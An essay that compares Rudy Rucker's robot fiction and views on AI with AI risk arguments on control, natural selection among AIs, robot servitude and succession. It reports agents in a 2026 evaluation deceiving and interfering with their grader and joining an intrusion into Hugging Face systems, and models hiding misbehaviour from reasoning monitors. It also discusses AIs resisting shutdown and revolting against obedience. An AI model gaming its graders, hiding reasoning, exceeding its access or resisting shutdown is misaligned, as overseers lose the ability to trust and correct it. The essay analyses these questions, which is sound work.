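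Gödel's version suits the boppers better. Ralph gained autonomy in 2001, in that he acted on his own goals and no longer put human orders first. His freedom can't have been unpredictability, because a complicated robot might carry out its orders in ways that nobody could foresee, while a free one might keep very regular habits. If Rucker is right about determinism, freeing a robot can only mean removing the built-in priority of human orders, since nobody has a power of choice outside the laws of physics to give it. Rucker's view undercuts one excuse for keeping robots as servants, that humans really choose while machines only follow their programs. It doesn't show that freeing them is wise, and whether people can control what they can't predict is a separate question.

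### Against trading the planet for a simulation

In "The Great Awakening", an essay he wrote in 2007, Rucker uses irreducibility to argue against some enthusiasts for digital minds. They imagine grinding planets into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and using it to simulate the old Earth with nothing lost.

Rucker replies that a simulation smaller than the Earth has to cut corners, because nature's computations have no shortcuts. Its inhabitants would get repeating backgrounds and neighbours as dull as the characters in bad novels. Grinding up the whole Earth would provide enough computing capacity, but it would destroy the patterns that the simulation was supposed to run. The machines could record everything first, down to the last pebble, but they would then be using a blade of grass's worth of matter to do what the blade of grass was already doing,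 and he asks why anyone would bother. By this reasoning, the virtual Earth in *Postsingular* had to be a poor copy, because it needed only part of the nants' computing power.

This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing would be lost. It is weaker against someone who wants a simulated world because it would be easy to alter or back up, or who would accept an approximation, since irreducibility rules out only an exact shortcut. The argument rests on a value judgement. Rucker thinks that ordinary matter, which in his view is always computing at full capacity, deserves more respect than it gets.

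His alternative is to wake nature up: "Instead of turning nature into chips, we'll turn chips into nature." Stones and trees would become conscious and able to talk, and digital computers would wither away. Here he defines consciousness as universal computation (the ability to emulate any other computer) plus memory and self-reflection. In 1982 he thought a rock only had to exist to be conscious, but under this definition it needs more memory. Rucker predicts that the memory will come from unrolling a hidden dimension of space, a prediction he cheerfully calls reckless.

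Read as a forecast of succession, the essay doesn't have machines replacing humanity. It predicts that chips will be as obsolete as vacuum tubes within a thousand years, while people will still be much as Bruegel painted them, even in a million. Rucker also doubts that artificial organisms could devour the planet, because bacteria and viruses have had some three billion years of practice at fighting for it. He writes that Mother Nature always wins in the long run, but warns that humans might not survive her win. The orphids, the helpful nanomachines in his *Postsingular*, stop multiplying at one or two per square millimetre because he supposes that they are well behaved, though he doesn't explain how anyone would make them so.

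### Neural networks instead of evolution

When Shirley asked Rucker in May 2023 which of his predictions had come true, he named two. One was that powerful AI would have to evolve. The other was the lifebox, his word for a store of a person's memories with software that answers as that person would. The store could hold a writer's books and emails or, for people who don't write, recordings of their conversation. The software would search it, turn the results into smooth answers and remember earlier conversations. He thought ChatGPT was starting to do pretty much this, and that bereaved families would want a lifebox. His own online version, Rudy's Lifebox, only searches his website.

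The prediction about evolution has held up less well. Rucker told Gill in 2026 that at Autodesk he wrote a program in which virtual ants evolved to get better at eating each other. The ants evolved through changes to a few numerical settings, but he was never sure he had given them enough settings, and they didn't evolve all that well. A second obstacle, besides the slowness of evolution, is that somebody has to decide what kind of system will evolve.

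Neural networks avoid both problems. Their designers use enormous numbers of simple, all-purpose units, without trying to specify the elements of thought or simulate a world full of competing creatures. The network repeatedly predicts the next word in a piece of real text, checks its prediction and adjusts its weights. Rucker finds the method almost insultingly dull, but he thinks that a large enough network goes through something like a phase transition, as when steam turns into water.

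In May 2023 Rucker was still describing ChatGPT's networks as artificially evolved. They aren't evolved programs in the strict sense, because training adjusts a single network rather than breeding from a population. Rucker was right that nobody would write out the finished program, and his 2005 guess that it might be a giant neural network was a good one, but he was wrong to expect that people would produce it by evolution.

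He told Gill that the details of how these networks work will always be opaque, and that this is "not a bad thing", because Gödel, Turing and the logician Alfred Tarski showed that it must be so. He put it more bluntly to Shirley: "When it comes to AI, if you can understand it, it's wrong." The theorems don't go that far. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof that a mind equal to ours is consistent, but it doesn't stop researchers from finding out what particular parts of a network do. Even if opacity proved unavoidable, it could still be dangerous.

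Shirley also asked whether fear of the new AI was misplaced or valid. Rucker replied, "Fear of what?" and then discussed jobs and online scams, which he treated as nothing new. He expected bots to take over the duller parts of people's work and leave them the part that involves dealing with other people. He also doubted that AI would improve itself in a runaway chain, since smart AIs might not want to design smarter ones. In the 2026 interview, Gill didn't ask him about an AI takeover, and Rucker named nuclear war as his "big fear" while talking about President Trump.

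### Bots that write like Rucker

Rucker and John Walker published a long dialogue about language models in December 2023, two months before Walker died. Rucker later misdated it to 2025. Walker asked ChatGPT for the meaning of life at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how often the model passes over the most likely next word. It produced platitudes at 0 and gibberish at 2. In *The Roaring Twenties*, Rucker (2023) had hoped for wit somewhere in between and concluded that turning up one dial doesn't produce genius.

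Walker suggested that people, too, may mostly be picking the most likely next word. Rucker resisted this idea. He would like to think that humans have access to the Muse, or to feelings that involve the whole body, and he said that they are "not mere computing systems". This is surprising because he had told Reese that he was a convert to Wolfram's view of the world as computation.

Rucker later tested ChatGPT himself while writing *Sqinks*, possibly his last novel, which is about a washed-up science fiction writer. He gave it the first half of the third chapter and asked it to write the rest in his style. In 2023 he had called ChatGPT's prose cheesy and even lamentable, but he was startled by how good this result was. It had new characters with clever names, a new device, some aliens, a plot twist, and nature descriptions that sounded like his but weren't copied from him. He still decided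 that the new section wasn't good enough ("I'm still the king"), but this was a single trial, and he had a professional stake in the result.

Rucker claims two advantages over the bots. One is a lifetime of facts and experiences, though he admits a lifebox could hold much of that. The other is that he is alive in a body, pays attention to the world and has emotions. He doubts that today's bots could convincingly turn a life into fiction as he does, but he hasn't tried to make them.

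In 1982 Rucker argued that a person could exchange one brain for another and hardly notice. In 2023 he told Shirley that a lifebox needs living flesh, with its hungers and fears, to be more than a ghost. He has partly returned to his 1970s belief that humans have something machines lack, but he now thinks a machine could acquire it, as the stored minds in his novel *Juicy Ghosts* do when they link up with living bodies.

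On his web page *Free Books by Rudy Rucker*, Rucker says he wants AIs to read his books and train on them, though he keeps the copyright. He told Gill that he had foreseen machines imitating people as early as 1979 and wanted them to imitate him. He thinks AIs learn from books as a young writer does, rather than by pasting pieces together, but that AI companies owe authors money for using pirated copies. He expects many new Rudy Rucker novels in the year 3000, and this seems to please him more than it worries him.

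## How Rucker's view compares with AI risk thinking

Rucker agrees with some of the people most afraid of AI about how AI minds come about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted", meaning that training shapes them and nobody can simply read the result. Rucker says much the same about neural networks, but he thinks their opacity is "not a bad thing". Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as Lawfare quotes them.

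Yudkowsky, Soares and others who argue about AI risk discuss real software, not Rucker's novels, so the comparisons with boppers aren't theirs.

### Can anyone build in control?

Rucker's novels suggest an argument against trying to control AI, though he never sets it out in full. People can't be sure a machine will stay obedient if they can't read its mind. Cobb Anderson expected some bopper to break loose within a few years, whatever the army wanted. An owner who relies on obedience will be unprepared when it fails, and will then face a machine with a grievance. It may be safer to free machines from the start and trade with them.

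Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people who can't verify a machine's obedience can't verify its goodwill either. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares also argues that humanity won't get a second try, and he wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence. In Rucker's novel *Postsingular*, a boy could run the planet-eating machines backwards, but nobody should count on being able to do that in reality.

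Rucker also accepts opacity because he thinks the theorems of Gödel and Turing make it unavoidable. Turing proved that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program halts when given its own text. If the checker's answer is "halts", the contrary program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's answer about it is therefore wrong either way.

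Although Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, an engineer only has to check the one she is building, and it is easy to prove that many programs halt. For example, a program that starts from a whole number, subtracts one at each step and stops at zero will always finish, because a whole number can't go down forever without reaching zero. Programmers can also use a restricted language in which every loop has a fixed limit before it starts. Every program in that language halts, though some useful programs can't be written in it.

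People can often put limits on things they can't predict in detail, including opaque programs. A standard language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word or piece of a word, and the software around it can limit how many it produces. So an engineer who understands none of the model's weights can still prove that it will stop. Wolfram's computational irreducibility doesn't rule out such limits either. Rucker's artillery shell has to be simulated once air friction is included, but in still air its muzzle speed sets an upper limit on its height.

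"Never harm a human" is much harder to specify than "stop after a thousand words", because harm depends on what happens in the world outside the program, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The theorems don't rule out control, though Rucker sometimes seems to think they do, but the halting example doesn't show that anybody knows how to control a superintelligence.

The evidence from real systems is worrying. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 AI agents. The agents spent much of their effort studying the grading system, trying to deceive it or interfering with it. About 700 also took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an earlier experiment, researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong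 pressure, the models learned to hide it and kept misbehaving. This doesn't look much like Ralph Numbers's revolt, since the systems seem to have been after good marks rather than freedom, but it does show that training can fail to produce the behaviour developers want, even when they are looking for the problem.

### Does evolution produce minds worth welcoming?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition will produce selfish AI whether or not anyone intends it. His 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Rucker's boppers meet all three. Cosmic rays and merged programs make them vary, each new body inherits its predecessor's software, and a bopper that can't get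 parts in time usually dies.

Real AI systems could meet the conditions too. Companies customize them for different uses, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. An AI system that is harder to switch off is more likely to survive. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. A company that refuses to use such agents may lose to one that does. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies hand over more and more decisions to AI, until humans no longer have much say in what the next generation of AI is like.

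GAX, the chip factory in *Software* that absorbs one worker's mind and locks out the rest, could illustrate Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks adds that unchecked evolution would also be bad for the AIs, because arms races waste resources and cause suffering, a view the small boppers who fight GAX would share.

Still, the process that produced GAX also produced Ralph, who believes in trade between equals, and Wagstaff, who takes risks to save an old man's brain. Cooperation also evolves in nature. Hendrycks gives the example of vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group. But he argues that animals mostly help their relatives or those who can return the favour, and that humans wouldn't be able to return an AI's favours for long. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and they are much more closely related to cows than to any AI.

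Lo and Zhao of MIT use a mathematical model to show when selection would favour AI that helps people. Copies of an AI system often share the same weights and computers, so one failure can affect them all at once. If people restore helpful systems first, helpfulness works as a kind of insurance against such failures.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a selfish line of AIs triples in an ordinary generation, while a helpful line only doubles because it uses resources to help people. Every fourth generation, a shared failure hits both lines. People rescue the helpful line, which keeps half its copies, while the selfish line keeps a tenth. Over four generations, the selfish line grows by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 2.7 and the helpful line by 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 4, so the helpful line grows faster. But if the selfish line learns to repair itself and also keeps half its copies, it grows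 by a factor of 13.5 and soon takes over.

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour if people can tell which AIs have helped them and the AIs still need people for repairs. Both conditions can fail over time. Judging AIs takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people have an incentive to leave it to others. Even if some helpfulness persists, it may be too little for humanity to survive. But if AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population weakens them too, so they can't drive humans to extinction.

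The boppers have no such dependence, because they mine their own ore, etch their own chips and build their own bodies. Ralph says the two races need each other. That may be true in 2020, but nothing in the boppers' way of life guarantees it will stay true.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object to Hendrycks's argument on other grounds. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but deny that its development has much in common with evolution in the wild. Developers choose what to change, have some idea of what the change will do, and borrow improvements from their rivals. They can select for docility and obedience, as people have done with domestic animals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly claims that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic. On this view, AI is more likely to flatter people with unrealistic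 beliefs than to conquer them. Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that appearing useful also gets a product adopted, and that appearing useful may be easier for a system that knows more than its users.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they were to "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Cobb bred his robots at first, but then turned them loose on the Moon. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether real AI will end up like the boppers, but they would all have advised Cobb against releasing his robots.

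### Is revolt against built-in obedience justified?

The philosopher Steve Petersen observes in *Designing People to Serve* that robot fiction almost always sets the fantasy of intelligent servants against the guilt of owning slaves. The robot is often a sympathetic antihero, and the guilt turns into fear of an uprising. Rucker's *Software* fits this description.

According to the slavery argument against Asimov's Three Laws, if a robot has a mind like a person's, its interests matter as much as a person's. The laws rank its survival below any human order, however trivial. Treating a person that way would be wrong, so it is also wrong to treat the robot that way, and the robot may refuse. Ralph's refusal in 2001 is hard to condemn if he has such a mind, and Rucker writes him as though he does.

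In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen grants that robots might one day have intelligence comparable to ours but still defends building them to serve, provided they want to. A robot that loves doing laundry isn't missing a life it would rather lead. Its designer also didn't force a free robot into the task, because the robot didn't exist before it was designed. The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would allow people to engineer humans who are eager to serve. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can explain why even engineering such humans would be wrong, and that their explanations don't apply to robots.

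The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that a servant's enthusiasm isn't enough to justify its servitude. In "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), they imagine a conscious space probe designed to delight in diving into the sun for a small scientific gain. It dies happy, but only because its designers made it undervalue its own life. They think an AI with a person's moral standing should have enough self-respect to appreciate its own worth and enough freedom to explore values other than those it started with. In "Against Willing Servitude", Bales (2024) likewise argues that making AIs with moral status into willing servants would violate their autonomy.

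Rucker's boppers do something like this to Manchile in *Wetware*. They program most of what he knows and plan his assassination as part of his mission. The robot bartenders on the Louisville riverboat differ because Willy Taze has to make them unfit for any better job. Petersen's defence would apply to them only if they wanted to tend bar. It doesn't apply to Ralph, who wanted something else as soon as he could refuse.

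Schwitzgebel and Garza seem to have a stronger argument than Petersen. Petersen shows that a willing servant may have no complaint, but a person can be wronged without complaining, and a designer who chooses what the servant will want also chooses whether it will ever complain. Their reply carries a risk, though, because a powerful AI with the freedom to rethink its values might give up the ones that keep humans safe.

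People could avoid the problem by not building such robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, not companions. Her proposal makes sense only for machines that nobody can wrong, although the title sounds like a defence of what Ralph hated. It is uncertain whether people will settle for such machines. A writer for the World Economic Forum (2018) sees a conflict between the stated aim of building ever smarter machines and people's hopes for "better and better slaves", but doesn't predict how it will end.

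The case for robot rights and the case for caution both count against building a robot like Ralph, since controlling him would be unjust and freeing him might be dangerous. The two conflict only once he exists. Hendrycks worries that AIs might take on human traits to win sympathy, and that governments might then give them a right not to be switched off, which would make it harder to take back power from them. Ralph would be owed at least that right. But the boppers' right to stop serving humans wouldn't entitle them to take anyone's brain.

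### Would successors preserve what matters?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring, and that people could eventually let them take over, as parents do with their children. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and reward, holds a similar view. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

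Even if all of this is right, it doesn't make succession good, and Sutton told Patel that outcomes could be bad as well as good. He still encourages people to feel proud. He is open to change because he thinks humanity's record is poor, and he thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship would be no reason to hand them power. He would rather give AI sound values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and suggested that people should also want change to be voluntary.

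Human consent is a good test of a succession, and the successions in Rucker's fiction mostly fail it. Nobody asks Della Taze whether she will carry the first meatbop, or asks the world about the ants. Cobb agrees to give up his brain, but only after the boppers have lured him to the Moon with a lie. A real succession would also be hard to get consent for, since it would affect everyone and billions of people would have to agree.

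Sutton also welcomes AI because he expects people to understand it, a reason Rucker couldn't accept. He told Patel that the universe is passing from an age of replication, in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design, in which people will understand the intelligence they create and be able to change it. Rucker thinks that if you can understand an AI, it's wrong. If Rucker, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that these minds are opaque, humanity would be handing its future to successors it doesn't understand.

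Hendrycks finds the wish for AI successors alarming and names Sutton among those who hold it. He thinks many of them confuse what evolution favours with what is good. He also argues, on their own cosmic terms, that slowing down AI might at worst deprive a future civilization of a few galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry, that competition might favour systems that are highly capable but feel nothing. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced civilization in which nobody is conscious, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children. Moravec's picture of humans as proud parents would then be badly mistaken, because no conscious being would inherit what they had built.

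Rucker's hylozoism removes Bostrom's worry about a future without consciousness. If all matter is in some sense alive and aware, machines are too, and no future could be empty. But a planet of gravel would also be aware, so hylozoism gives no reason to prefer a civilization to the gravel. In "The Great Awakening", Rucker used a stricter definition, under which a conscious thing needs memory and the ability to reflect on itself. A very capable machine might lack that ability, so Bostrom's worry still applies under this definition.

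Neither version makes up for human deaths, because a person's memories, plans and attachments end even if their atoms are still aware. Rucker evidently feels this, since he treats the return of the Earth and its people in *Postsingular* as a rescue. He also doesn't look forward to a world without humans, as his essay predicts that they will still be around in a million years. He is a much less committed successionist than Moravec or Sutton, and his novels give him more reason to fear succession than his philosophy does.

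### Human control in late 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, revises the company's description of how its models should behave. It has five main values, and the company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

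Under the Spec, a model should work out what people mean and what they might think after reflection, without substituting its own judgement for theirs. This is subtler than the plain obedience of Asimov's second law. The Spec ranks the people giving instructions, as Asimov ranked his laws. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers work within them, and users direct the model within both. None of the five values corresponds to Asimov's third law, which told robots to protect themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models must actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and should report any disagreement. Ralph could have objected under these rules but couldn't have led a revolt. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI has also removed a section telling models to love humanity, and he doesn't consider the removal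 a matter of style.

The British government wants human control of AI to be permanent. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He fears a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, much as the boppers did after Cobb left them on the Moon. Britain will seek an international agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Under the first guardrail, AI would do what people want, and people would be able to tell when it was going wrong and step in. The other guardrails cover openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

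Taken literally, "always" would rule out even the voluntary succession Sutton hopes for, and Burnham makes no exception for an AI that turns out to be a person. No one yet knows how to keep the promise, either. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's methods for making AI safe, and says nobody has dependable evidence that these methods would hold up as AI grows stronger, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
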